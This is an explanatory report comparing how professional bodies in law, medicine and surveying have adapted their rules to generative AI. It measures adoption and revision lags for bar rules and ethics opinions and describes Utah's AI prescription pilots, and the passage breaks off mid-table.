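# Can Professional Self-Regulation Keep Pace with Fast-Changing AI?

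## What is professional self-regulation, and what would keeping pace mean?

Under professional self-regulation, the members of an occupation make the rules for their own work and enforce them against one another, either alone or under powers given to them by the state. Law, medicine, accounting and engineering all work this way to some degree. Their professional bodies set standards for members, and some can also license and discipline them. The question of whether such arrangements can adapt quickly enough to AI arises in two settings. Professionals now use AI in work for which they are personally accountable, and the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have written codes of their own.

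### How a profession governs itself

Control begins at entry, because the state forbids people to practise without a licence. Candidates usually earn one through a degree, an examination and a character check. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, the legal scholar Claudia Haupt (2019) traces American licensing to the states' police powers (their general authority to protect the public) and describes its core purpose as ensuring competence. Clients lack the knowledge they are paying for, so they are badly placed to judge a professional's competence and rely partly on the licence instead.

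Once admitted, a member must follow a code of conduct covering matters such as confidentiality, conflicts of interest and honesty. Codes generally include a duty of competence, which requires members to have and maintain the knowledge and skill their work requires. A member who was competent at admission can become incompetent by not keeping up with new technology, so many licensing authorities require continuing education, typically a set number of hours over a year or two. Hours are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of learning, and members can often complete them without studying any new technology.

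Discipline usually starts with a complaint from a client, a colleague or a judge. Staff of the disciplinary body investigate, a panel hears the serious cases, and penalties range from a private warning to suspension or removal from the profession. This process is the last resort. The preamble to the lawyers' code in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Supreme Court Rules* (1994) states that compliance "depends primarily upon understanding and voluntary compliance", then on the opinion of peers and the public, and finally on disciplinary proceedings.

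Ordinary courts, which the profession does not run, also regulate its members by enforcing duties of loyalty and care and hearing malpractice claims. Haupt explains that the malpractice standard comes from the profession's own custom, so what members normally do with a new tool eventually affects what the law expects of them.

### The ladder of instruments

A profession has several levels of rules, which differ in how binding they are and who can change them. The table uses American lawyers as an example. In medicine or accounting, a licensing board acting under a statute typically has the role that the court has for lawyers.

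| Instrument | Who can change it | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | Fully binding |
| Court rule | The state's highest court | Binding on every lawyer the state licenses; a breach can lead to discipline |
| Model rule | A national professional body | Binds nobody until a state authority adopts it |
| Official comment | The body that issued the model, or the court for its own version | Explains the rule and adds no obligation |
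| Advisory opinion | An ethics committee or board | Persuasive; does not bind the court |
| Practical guidance | Committees or staff of a professional body | No formal force |

A model rule can take years to become a court rule. The preface to the American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* describes six years of study and drafting before the association, a national body of lawyers, had a text to vote on. Its House of Delegates approved that text in August 1983, but the vote did not change any lawyer's obligations. In Arkansas, the state bar association studied the model, endorsed it with amendments in January 1985 and petitioned the state's highest court, which issued its opinion in *Matter of Arkansas Bar Ass'n* (1985) that December.

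Guidance below the level of formal rules can change faster because fewer people have to agree. One example is the advisory opinion, a professional body's non-binding statement of how existing rules apply to a new situation. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinions* page describes its opinions as "advisory only" and names the state Supreme Court as the final arbiter of the rules. In Minnesota, according to the Minnesota State Board of Professional Responsibility's *The Legal Force and Effect of Opinions Issued by the State Board*, both the board and the state's Supreme Court regard the board's opinions as interpretations that guide lawyers' conduct, although the court need not follow them. The board can revise them as it sees fit. An opinion therefore carries more weight than its formal status suggests, and a lawyer who ignored one would find it hard to plead ignorance before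 a disciplinary panel.

Opinions can also become outdated when the rules they interpret change. Washington substantially amended its rules in 2006, and the bar association warns that the language of older opinions may no longer match the current rules. The association withdraws opinions that have stopped being useful.

The claim that a profession "has responded to AI" is therefore ambiguous. A committee might publish a guide to chatbots within weeks while the binding rules stay the same. That could be adequate if the existing rules are general enough to cover chatbots, or it could leave the only specific advice in a document that nobody has to follow.

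### A licence and a pledge

A regulator can take away a licensed professional's right to practice. If it strikes off a surgeon, she cannot lawfully operate, even if patients still want to hire her. She also cannot opt out of the profession's code without leaving the profession.

A company that signs a voluntary pledge, by contrast, usually writes or negotiates the text. It judges its own compliance unless it has agreed to let someone else do so, and it can amend or withdraw the pledge and carry on with the same business. No professional body can strike an AI company off. Some broken promises do have legal consequences. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists claims over unfair and deceptive practices among the legal remedies that support informal commitments.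 But a deception claim is strongest against a company that broke a promise while still advertising it, and much weaker if the company openly rewrote the promise first.

Discipline is also aimed at people. Haupt points out that the threat of sanctions may push a human adviser back to the professional standard but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. Punishing the programmers makes less sense the more independently the system operates. In a large company, hundreds of employees may also have contributed to a decision, and few of them hold a licence that could be revoked.

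Evidence about professions therefore applies unevenly to AI companies. If licensed professionals neglect a duty even when their livelihood depends on it, there is little reason to expect more from companies that can abandon a pledge without penalty. Good compliance among doctors or lawyers is weaker evidence, because AI companies lack the pressure that may have produced it. However, only a few large companies build frontier AI, and journalists, governments and rivals can watch them more closely than any bar association can watch all its members.

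### The case for and against

Supporters of self-regulation argue first that practitioners know where the work goes wrong and which precautions are worth taking, knowledge that a legislature would have to get from others. A committee of practitioners can also issue an opinion without waiting for parliamentary time, and members' fees, rather than taxes, can pay for the system. The Missouri preamble adds a political argument, which applies especially to lawyers, that a profession is better able to challenge abuses of government power if it does not depend on government for the right to practise.

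The main objection to self-regulation is that the people who write the rules must also follow them. Complying with strict rules takes time and money, so a body that members elect and fund has reason to prefer mild ones, and members may hesitate to end a colleague's career over a mistake they can imagine making. Rules can also protect members from competition. Haupt notes that critics of occupational licensing object to its effect on the distribution of wealth, and that opponents have historically challenged ethics codes as restraints on trade. The Missouri preamble acknowledges this danger by directing the profession to make rules in the public interest and not to further "parochial or self-interested concerns of the bar". In the extreme case, which scholars call capture, a regulator comes to serve those it regulates over the public. Even an honest body may have only weak sanctions, or may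 seldom use its strong ones.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. It affects governments at least as much as professions. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US regulators had never updated 68 percent of federal regulations and had updated another 17 percent only once. Some of those rules presumably needed no updating, so the figures are better evidence of how rarely government revisits its rules than of how many are obsolete.

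Some delay in making rules is sensible. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, gives two reasons why rule-makers deliberately wait. They want to avoid stifling an invention before its benefits appear, and they want evidence that it will last, since a rule for a product that fails is wasted effort. But waiting also creates a problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its effects to control it well. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses have built their routines around it, and change is difficult. Margan thinks the usual strategy of waiting for a technology to mature is especially risky with AI, because the technology may have changed again before the rule comes into force.

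One proposed response is soft law, meaning guidance, codes and pledges that set expectations but are not directly enforceable as law. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues for it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Soft law is easier to try out and abandon than hard law, and it can cross borders. On this view, the realistic alternative to an imperfect code is often a long period with no rules. Marchant recalls people insisting, some 15 years earlier, that only hard law could govern nanotechnology. In 2021 the United States still had no hard law specific to it.

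Marchant's own data show the weakness of the approach. With Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Marchant compiled 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that their commitments were met. The more effective programmes had some credible indirect enforcement and were seen as legitimate. Leading journals, for instance, refuse stem-cell papers from researchers who cannot show that they followed agreed standards. Marchant also concedes that companies follow guidelines most readily when they benefit from doing so, and that following AI guidelines will sometimes mean giving up profit. These concessions seriously weaken the case for governing frontier AI through pledges.

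Professional rules include both hard and soft law. A court rule on lawyers' conduct is hard law, while the advisory opinion that interprets it is soft law. A profession can use advisory opinions, which are quicker to issue, because a binding rule backs them, whereas a company's pledge may have no such backing.

### Three lags and a simple measure

"Slow" can refer to three delays. Revision lag is the time between a technology coming into use and the rule-maker issuing guidance or a rule on it. Adoption lag is the time between a model rule being issued and the authorities with binding power adopting it. These two lags add up when a profession works through model rules. Enforcement lag is the time between a breach and the sanction for it, and it starts again with each breach.

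Months alone say little about whether a lag is long. Two years is brisk for a rule on bridge materials and might be hopeless for one on software. A simple correction is to divide the lag by the interval between material changes in the technology:

pace ratio = lag ÷ interval between material changes

A change is material if it alters what a careful practitioner should do. A ratio below 1 means the rule arrived before the next material change, and a ratio of 4 means the technology had time to change materially four times before the rule arrived.

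Suppose the members of a hypothetical surveyors' body start using an AI tool to inspect buildings. The body issues a model rule 18 months later, and the licensing authorities adopt it 12 months after that. If the tools change materially every six months, the ratio of response time to the time between changes is 18 ÷ 6 = 3 for the model rule and 30 ÷ 6 = 5 for the binding rule. If a surveyor then breaks the rule and the sanction takes two years, the ratio for discipline is 24 ÷ 6 = 4, and the published decision will concern a tool that most other surveyors have stopped using.

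Given the Collingridge dilemma, a rule issued on the first day would probably be a bad one, so the aim is not a ratio of zero.

### How fast AI is moving

The interval is the hard part of the measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many standard tests into one capabilities index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without that feature improved by 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026.

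Thirteen models in Epoch AI's reasoning series set a new high between September 2024 and June 2026, or one every seven and a half weeks. Dividing the surveyors' 18 months by that interval gives a ratio of about 10. But many of these records were trivial to practitioners. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, far inside the margin of error, while o1 had beaten o1-mini by 6. If a material change comes only once a year, the ratio is 1.5.

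Costs have changed even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to under fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year, and Roodman and Bye caution against treating their numbers as exact. Even at the lower rate, a tool that only large firms can afford when a committee begins drafting rules may be in every small practice by the time the committee reports.

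Benchmarks can exaggerate how much daily work has changed. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led the index. For professional practice, an interval of six months to a year therefore seems more reasonable than seven weeks. That is a judgement, so anyone who quotes a pace ratio for AI should also give the interval.

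A low ratio would still not be enough. An ethics committee could publish an opinion within a month and get the substance wrong, perhaps by warning members about errors that newer models no longer make and missing the ones they do. It could also publish good advice that few members read. Keeping pace requires timely, correct advice that changes what practitioners do, and a publication date is evidence only of timeliness. To check whether the advice is correct, researchers can compare it with how current systems fail. Evidence of changed behaviour has to come from disciplinary files, court records and surveys of practice, and it is patchier and tends to arrive years later.

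## How quickly did lawyers' rules follow new technology?

American lawyers are the best-documented case of a profession adapting its rules to technology. Each state's highest court controls the state's conduct rules for lawyers, so the 50 states and the District of Columbia have each had to decide whether to adopt the same model text, and nearly all of their decisions have dates. There are enough dates to measure the lag in two episodes, the spread of a technology clause that the American Bar Association (ABA) wrote in 2012 and the response to generative AI since late 2022.

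### Nine words about technology

In August 2012 the ABA's House of Delegates amended Comment 8 to Model Rule 1.1, the model rule on competence. The comment already advised lawyers to keep abreast of changes in the law and its practice, and the House added "including the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". The clause names no device or program, so it applies to chatbots as well as email.

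LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence* is a running list of the places that have adopted the clause. In it, the blogger Robert Ambrogi recalls describing the vote as a sea change. That is a strong description of nine words in a comment that added no obligation, but the clause did make it harder for a lawyer to argue that competence meant knowing only the law, and it gave the states a common text to consider.

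States varied widely in how long they took to act on the ABA's vote. Rhode Island acted too late to be included in the blog's count, but its order appears in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026), the papers for a meeting of that court's committee on conduct rules. The table uses the date of each decision where the list gives one.

| Point in the spread | Jurisdiction | Decision | Time since the ABA's vote |
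|---|---|---|---|
| First of 51 | Delaware | January 2013 | 5 months |
| A quarter (13th) | Minnesota | February 2015 | 2 years 6 months |
| Half (26th) | Florida | September 2016 | 4 years 1 month |
| Three-quarters (39th) | Hawaii | August 2021 | 9 years |
| 40th | District of Columbia | April 2025 | 12 years 8 months |
| 41st | Rhode Island | June 2026 | 13 years 10 months |

The median adoption lag was therefore about four years, and this figure is fairly robust. Montana has adopted the clause but has no date on the list, so the table includes only 41 of at least 42 adopters. If Montana acted early, the midpoint would move from Florida to Oklahoma, making the median date ten days earlier. Nine states, including Georgia and New Jersey, are not listed as adopters in either source. A mean would have to leave them out, but the median does not depend on when, or whether, they act. New York's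 entry is an act of the state bar association, whereas most of the others are court decisions.

Some jurisdictions acted much later than the median. Twenty-one had acted by the end of 2015 and 32 by the end of 2017, but only seven more followed in the next four years. The list has no entries dated 2022, 2023 or 2024, so the remaining jurisdictions did not rush to act when ChatGPT arrived.

Almost all of the lag came before a court decided to change its rules. After the decision, Arkansas and Colorado applied the change immediately, and Delaware did so after about six weeks. Connecticut, one of the slower states, took six and a half months.

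Lawyers in the slower states already had a general duty of competence, so they could not simply ignore technology in the meantime. Some also had specific advice. In 2015, more than five years before California adopted the clause, its state bar issued an ethics opinion on electronic discovery, the exchange of digital evidence before a trial. Under the opinion, lawyers handling litigation had to be competent in electronic discovery or work with someone who was. The opinion cited the ABA's Comment 8, which was not yet part of California's rules. Neither text was binding, but the opinion gave California litigators clear guidance.

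The revision lag is harder to calculate here because "relevant technology" has no single starting date, but it was long by any reasonable measure. Lawyers had been using email for well over a decade when the ABA amended the comment. In May 2017 the ABA was still issuing an opinion on the ethics of email, which LawNext called a major ruling.

### Inside a rules committee

The papers from Colorado help explain why even a willing state takes so long. The committee that advises the Colorado Supreme Court on conduct rules scheduled four meetings for 2026, in January, April, July and October. A subcommittee presented a proposal on volunteer lawyers at free clinics in January and again in April. Members spent much of the April discussion on the phrase "client file". Some clinics return every document after a half-hour consultation and keep nothing, so a badly worded rule might have required volunteers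 to create unnecessary files. Other members worried that vulnerable clients would later want copies. The chair sent the draft back, and the subcommittee returned with a third version in July.

These objections were sensible, and discussing them probably improved the rule. But with a quarterly calendar, each round of corrections added three months, and even then the committee can only recommend a text to the court.

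The same committee also had to consider a new version of Model Rule 1.14, on clients who have difficulty making decisions. The ABA adopted it in February 2026, and the committee responded promptly. By April it had read the new rule, members had called it clearer and less paternalistic than the old one, and five of them had agreed to study whether Colorado should adopt it. A subcommittee report, a committee recommendation and a court decision were still to come.

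Members spent less time on AI at that meeting. The chair told them that an AI transcription tool would take internal notes. Later, they briefly discussed AI developments, including other jurisdictions' new procedural rules on AI-generated evidence.

Colorado adopted the 2012 clause in April 2016, and by June 2026 it had gone further by adding Comment 9, which names AI, to its competence rule. The comment lists ten other rules that a lawyer's use of technology may affect, including those on fees, confidentiality and honesty towards courts. Under the comment, relying on technology does not reduce a lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgement. Colorado had first acted a decade earlier, so this revision does not count as a late adoption.

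Lawyers who want a quick answer have learned to seek an ethics opinion instead of a formal rule change. An AI and innovation task force of the Colorado Bar Association recommended an ethics opinion on companies that run the business side of law firms, often with money from outside investors. It argued in part that an opinion would not require the state's Supreme Court to change a rule. According to the task force, Colorado firms were already operating under the framework of an opinion that Texas issued in February 2025. The Texas opinion had thus spread to Colorado without formal adoption, while it took more than four years for half the states to adopt Comment 8.

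### From opinion to model text

The ABA has taken even longer to move advice from its ethics opinions into the model rules. In August 2026 its House of Delegates considered six resolutions, numbered 101A to 101F, to add advice from older opinions to the comments on the rules. The proposals, which appear in the Colorado Supreme Court's papers, drew on eight opinions issued between 2009 and 2022.

The oldest of the eight opinions, from 2009, interpreted prosecutors' ethical duty to disclose evidence to the defence as stricter in some respects than their constitutional duty, because they must disclose favourable evidence earlier and even if it is not important enough to affect the case. This interpretation took 17 years to reach the proposed comment. An opinion from 2011 on changing a fee mid-case took 15 years, and one from 2018 on telling clients about a lawyer's own serious mistakes took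 eight. The most recent, from 2022, took four. The median age of the eight opinions was nine and a half years.

Resolution 101C is the one most closely related to technology. It concerns lawyers who respond to bad online reviews by revealing what a client told them, because they believe an exception to confidentiality lets them defend themselves. The ABA rejected that reading in a 2021 opinion, and the proposed comment repeats the point five years later.

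These delays seem to have come from a lack of urgency rather than disagreement. In all six resolutions, the sponsors wrote "None" under the heading for known opposition inside or outside the ABA. They presented most of the changes as clarification, and lawyers who looked up the opinions already had the answer. But a state that copied the model rules during those years copied them without the advice in the opinions.

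The eight opinions are not a random sample, because a package meant to clear a backlog will contain old material. The ABA can act faster. Resolution 100, from the same meeting, proposed updating three comments to match the new Rule 1.14 only six months after the House adopted that rule.

The House met on 3 and 4 August. The law firm Sullivan Papain, which had a lawyer at the conference, lists amendments to the ABA's conduct rules among the business the House considered. Law360's *ABA To Assess Aggressive BigLaw Campus Recruitment* reports that the House approved clarifications on client confidentiality and prosecutors' responsibilities on the first day, subjects that match resolutions 101C and 101E.

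None of the seven resolutions concerned AI. Later that month, a New York City Bar Association committee called for a national framework on AI in the model rules, as reported in Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The ABA had already published an opinion on generative AI in July 2024. If that opinion's advice took as long to reach the model comments as the advice in the package's median opinion, it would get there in early 2034. If the states then repeated their record on Comment 8, half of them would adopt it by early 2038. These dates are an illustration rather than a forecast, since several states have stopped waiting for the ABA.

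### The response to generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The State Bar of California, the public agency that regulates the state's lawyers under its Supreme Court, issued practical guidance on generative AI in 2023, within 13 months of the release. The American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024, 20 months after the release. According to Ezel's *American Bar Association Ethics Opinions*, a summary by a legal-AI vendor, the opinion allows lawyers to use generative AI but requires them to understand its limits, check its output independently, and get a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case.

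Both documents interpret existing rules. In California, the push to change the rules came from the state Supreme Court, which wrote to the State Bar on 22 August 2025, directing it to consider moving principles from the 2023 guidance into the conduct rules. The court also wanted the State Bar to consider further guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

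The State Bar of California's ethics committee approved a first set of drafts on 13 March 2026. In *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bar maintains that the current rules already govern AI. It proposes amending them anyway because AI tools have spread and lawyers kept citing false or non-existent authorities in court. The drafts cover six rules, on competence, communication with clients, confidentiality, honesty towards courts, and the supervision of lawyers and of other staff. They change only the comments, so the text of the rules will stay the same even if the court adopts every amendment.

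Lawyers and the public had 45 days to respond to the first drafts, and the committee then rewrote three of the six. The first version of the competence comment required lawyers to review and verify any output the technology generated. The second requires them to exercise professional judgement about every aspect of its use, including what they enter, while the explicit duty to verify applies to legal authorities they cite. For example, a lawyer who asked an AI tool to summarise a contract would have had a plain duty to check the summary under the first draft, while the second leaves more to the lawyer's judgement.

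The comment on communication also became milder. At first it required lawyers to give clients enough information to make an informed decision whenever the technology created a significant risk or materially affected the scope, cost or manner of the work. Under the revised text, lawyers evaluate what clients need to know as part of their existing duty to keep them informed. On confidentiality, the committee changed "material" risk of misuse to "substantial" risk. It also added factors for lawyers to weigh, such as whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it.

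The second consultation on the six amendments closed on 6 August 2026, more than 44 months after ChatGPT's release. This is the latest step on record, and the amendments need the Supreme Court's approval to take effect. The State Bar of California's summary of the amendments shows no provision specific to AI agents, although the court had raised agents a year earlier. The practical guidance was easier to change, and the bar's trustees approved a revision in May, before the second consultation began.

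Rhode Island's Supreme Court instead amended the competence comment and issued guidelines on generative AI in a single order, dated 17 June 2026. The comment refers to "existing and developing technology" and does not mention AI. The specifics are in the guidelines, which the court describes as advisory, without the force of law and open to continuing revision. Rhode Island took nearly 14 years to adopt a technology clause, but its highest court was among the first state high courts to issue their own guidance on generative AI.

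The guidelines are detailed enough to be useful. If AI cuts a two-hour task to one hour, the lawyer may bill for only one. Lawyers don't have to tell clients about every use of AI, but they must disclose it if the client asks or if they enter client information into an AI system. They also remain responsible for what a chatbot on their website tells a potential client. Under separate guidelines, judges should never rely on AI-generated text when drafting decisions.

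Other bodies have issued only opinions and guidelines. Alabama is not on the list of states with a technology clause, but its state bar issued a formal opinion on AI in July 2026. The bar encouraged lawyers to use the technology and warned them to be open with clients so that they do not inflate their bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. The New York State Bar Association's House of Delegates approved the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October 2026. This document is much longer, at 96 pages, and has separate guidelines on verifying AI-assisted work, charging for it, and using AI to record and summarise conversations. The association is a voluntary body, so its guidelines are soft law.

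In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority covers all solicitors and the Bar Standards Board covers all barristers, who specialise in arguing cases in court, so rules don't have to be adopted state by state. The solicitors' regulator published a report on the risks of AI in November 2023. In January 2024 the Bar Council, which represents barristers but leaves discipline to the Bar Standards Board, issued guidance on ChatGPT and similar tools. Both documents came out before the ABA's opinion, and neither changed a binding rule. To change one, either regulator would need approval from a single oversight body, the Legal Services Board.

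The next table lists the main American steps in order. Its pace ratios are based on the assumption that AI changes materially every six months to a year. The lower figure in each range is for a one-year interval.

| Date | Step | Form | Months since ChatGPT | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | California's practical guidance | Guidance | At most 13 | At most 1.1–2.2 |
| July 2024 | ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory opinion | 20 | 1.7–3.3 |
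| August 2025 | California Supreme Court's letter | Instruction to the State Bar | 33 | No rule yet |
| March 2026 | First California drafts | Proposed comments | 39 | No rule yet |
| June 2026 | Rhode Island's order | General comment, advisory AI guidelines | 43 | 3.6–7.2 |
| August 2026 | Second California consultation closes | Proposed comments | 44 | Above 3.7–7.3 |
| October 2026 | New York's guidelines | Guidance | 47 | 3.9–7.8 |

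Counting from ChatGPT's release is somewhat harsh, because few lawyers relied on it in its first weeks. A later starting date would lower every ratio but not change their order. The earliest guidance roughly kept pace with the technology. California's amendments are already several material changes behind the technology, and the court has not yet adopted them.

The late dates for Alabama and New York show that soft law is not always quick. A committee can publish an opinion within a year, but nothing requires it to. In the meantime, lawyers in slower states could read California's guidance or the ABA's opinion, as Colorado's firms did with Texas's opinion, but they could not be sure that their own disciplinary board would agree.

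### The wait before drafting

The 44 months in California fall into four stages. The State Bar took at most 13 months to issue its guidance. The longest stage followed, with at least 19 months passing before the court asked for rule changes, and in that time nobody had formally begun to turn the guidance into a rule. Drafting then took less than seven months, and the two rounds of consultation, including the rewriting between them, took less than five.

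The ABA's package shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Its opinions waited a median of nine and a half years, although the sponsors knew of no opposition. Comment 8 also fits, because most courts took years to decide on the change but put it into effect soon after approving it. The main delay, then, is the wait before a rule-maker takes up a change that others have already worked out, and that wait multiplies because dozens of separate authorities must each take it up. Consultation is a much smaller part of the total, so shortening it would save little time, and it would probably make the rules worse.

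Waiting to learn what a technology does is easier to defend for new subjects such as lawyers' use of AI agents, where a detailed rule written in 2023 would probably have been wrong. But lawyers already had a duty to check that the cases they cite exist, and the profession did not need three years of experience with chatbots to restate it. The court's letter asked the State Bar to draw on principles that the bar had published in 2023, and the extra time brought little new knowledge about them.

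Making someone responsible for starting revisions would help. In California, the court did this by letter, and a full set of drafts followed in under seven months. A standing requirement to review each new opinion after, say, a year would have a similar effect without relying on a court to notice the problem. Rhode Island reduces the need for such reviews by keeping the binding text general and putting the details where the court can easily revise them, but this means the specific advice is not binding.

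### Legislators move in

While the California bar was consulting on its comments, the state's legislators were working on a statute. *California votes for law to restrict use of genAI by lawyers* (World IP Review, 2026) reported that they had voted for it. On 8 October, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) still called it a bill. Carolino reports that the law firm Holland & Knight considers California one of the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of generative AI.

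So the legislature had voted on the subject while the bar's amendments were, on the public record, still proposals. If the bill takes effect, California lawyers could face a binding statute on generative AI before their profession has finished amending its comments. Legislation already sets some of their duties. For example, the second draft of the competence comment cites a section of the state's Business and Professions Code that allows lawyers to use only means consistent with the truth.

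A statute would bind every lawyer in the state without waiting for the court to approve new comments. But it would be harder to correct, because the bar's trustees could not revise it at a meeting, as they did with their guidance in May 2026. If lawmakers wrote detailed requirements for the tools of 2026, lawyers might have to keep following them after the tools had changed.

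## Did medicine, accounting, engineering and computing respond faster?

Some of these professions responded to generative AI faster than law did, but mostly with advice. The largest computing society published principles seven months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The federation of US medical boards issued a report after 17 months, and the American Bar Association issued its opinion after 20. Binding rules came later. Surveyors have had a mandatory standard on AI since March 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release, while California's amendments for lawyers are still pending.

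A fair comparison needs the same four dates for each profession: when the technology came into use, when members first had guidance, when a binding standard took effect, and when the rule-maker last revised its text. ChatGPT's release is a convenient starting date for generative AI, but it makes professions that used older kinds of AI look faster to respond than they were. Radiologists, for example, were using software to flag suspicious areas on mammograms in the late 1990s.

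### Telemedicine as a rehearsal

In the United States, state boards license and discipline physicians, and the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) writes model policies for them. The federation issued guidelines on medical use of the internet in 2002, replaced them with a telemedicine policy 12 years later, in April 2014, and replaced that policy eight years later, in April 2022, according to the FSMB's *The Appropriate Use of Telemedicine Technologies in the Practice of Medicine* (2022). Like the bar association's model rules, the federation's policies are not binding. JD Supra, a legal publishing service, called the 2014 policy advisory only and noted that each board would have to decide whether to change its own requirements.

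The pandemic forced the second revision. Telemedicine visits rose by more than 2,000 percent in the first six months of the public health emergency, which the US government declared in January 2020. In May 2021 the federation's chair appointed a group to revise the policy, and delegates adopted the new text 11 months later. The federation therefore took longer to start the revision than to complete it, as the California bar did with generative AI. Patients did not have to wait for the new policy, because states had already waived or modified licensing rules by emergency action. The federation asked its group to study those waivers, so the model policy followed changes already made in practice.

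The 2022 policy holds a physician on a video call to the same standard of care as one in a consulting room. Doctor and patient can begin their relationship online, but a physician may not prescribe based on a fixed questionnaire that leaves out necessary information. The policy also recommends limiting online prescribing to medicines considered safe. Both prescribing provisions soon became relevant to AI.

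### Advice on AI for doctors

The American Medical Association (AMA), a voluntary body that lobbies for physicians and publishes a widely used code of ethics, adopted its first policy on AI in June 2018. It published a fuller set of principles in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, but physicians could not lose their licences for violating either document.

The federation also started early, co-hosting a symposium on AI in November 2019. It then set up a taskforce, which advised treating AI as a tool and writing first about the duties of physicians who use it. The resulting document, the FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), follows that advice. Delegates from the 70 state boards adopted it in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024). It is nonbinding, but JD Supra considered it significant because those boards regulate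 physicians.

Its main principle is that the physician answers for any harm. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a clinical reason, and one who rejects it should record why. If the system is too complex to explain step by step, the physician should still offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its answer. Boards should scrutinise a tool more as its work comes closer to practising medicine. Because the AMA represents physicians, whereas the boards discipline them, it is unsurprising that the AMA used its 2023 principles to argue for limits on physicians' liability for AI.

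Some of the report's details were out of date when the delegates voted. It puts the largest language model at about 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. That was the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, but Google had described a model three times as large in April 2022. The report's advice does not depend on a model's size, so the error did not affect it.

The boards' legal powers leave a more serious gap. They can regulate licensed physicians but not tools, and the federation warned them against overreaching. That division works as long as a physician stands between the software and the patient.

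The General Medical Council regulates all UK doctors but has not written a separate AI standard. Its *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* is a question-and-answer resource on applying the existing professional standards. A survey reported by Pulse Today, a magazine for general practitioners, found that a fifth of GPs already used AI in clinical practice, most often ChatGPT. The council received its first eight complaints about doctors' use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026, according to HSJ (2026), a health-service trade journal. HSJ describes the council's guidance as a response to these complaints. The Medical Council of New Zealand, the national regulator, published its *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* in March 2026, nearly two years after the American federation.

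### Utah authorises AI prescribing

Utah went further than the medical bodies had proposed. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for one company at a time through agreements that let the company test a product under supervision. The Utah Code (2024) requires each agreement to specify the limits on the product's use, the safeguards and the relief granted. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also agree. In medicine that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, and the physicians on the Medical Licensing Board only advise it.

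The first prescribing pilot lets Doctronic, a health-technology company, use AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. It covers 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reported that Utah made exceptions to its laws on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told the outlet that practitioners see the legal lines between medical jobs as "kind of sacred". He added that the state's commerce department, which houses the office, redraws such lines all the time.

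Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In a letter of 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill calls for clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing a drug without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years.

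Officials answered the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still approving every renewal, and they pointed out that the board's role was advisory. They had consulted medical specialists before the launch but had chosen those specialists themselves, so the board's complaint about being left out was fair. The state has since changed its process so that a working group from the board reviews proposals before approval.

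The state's second kind of pilot is more ambitious. In October 2026 an app from Nolla Health began issuing new prescriptions for acne. Adult patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer patients with severe acne and those who are pregnant. Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages, which Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, set out from the company's announcement:

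| Stage | Physician review | Scale and minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it is issued | First 100 patients, four weeks |
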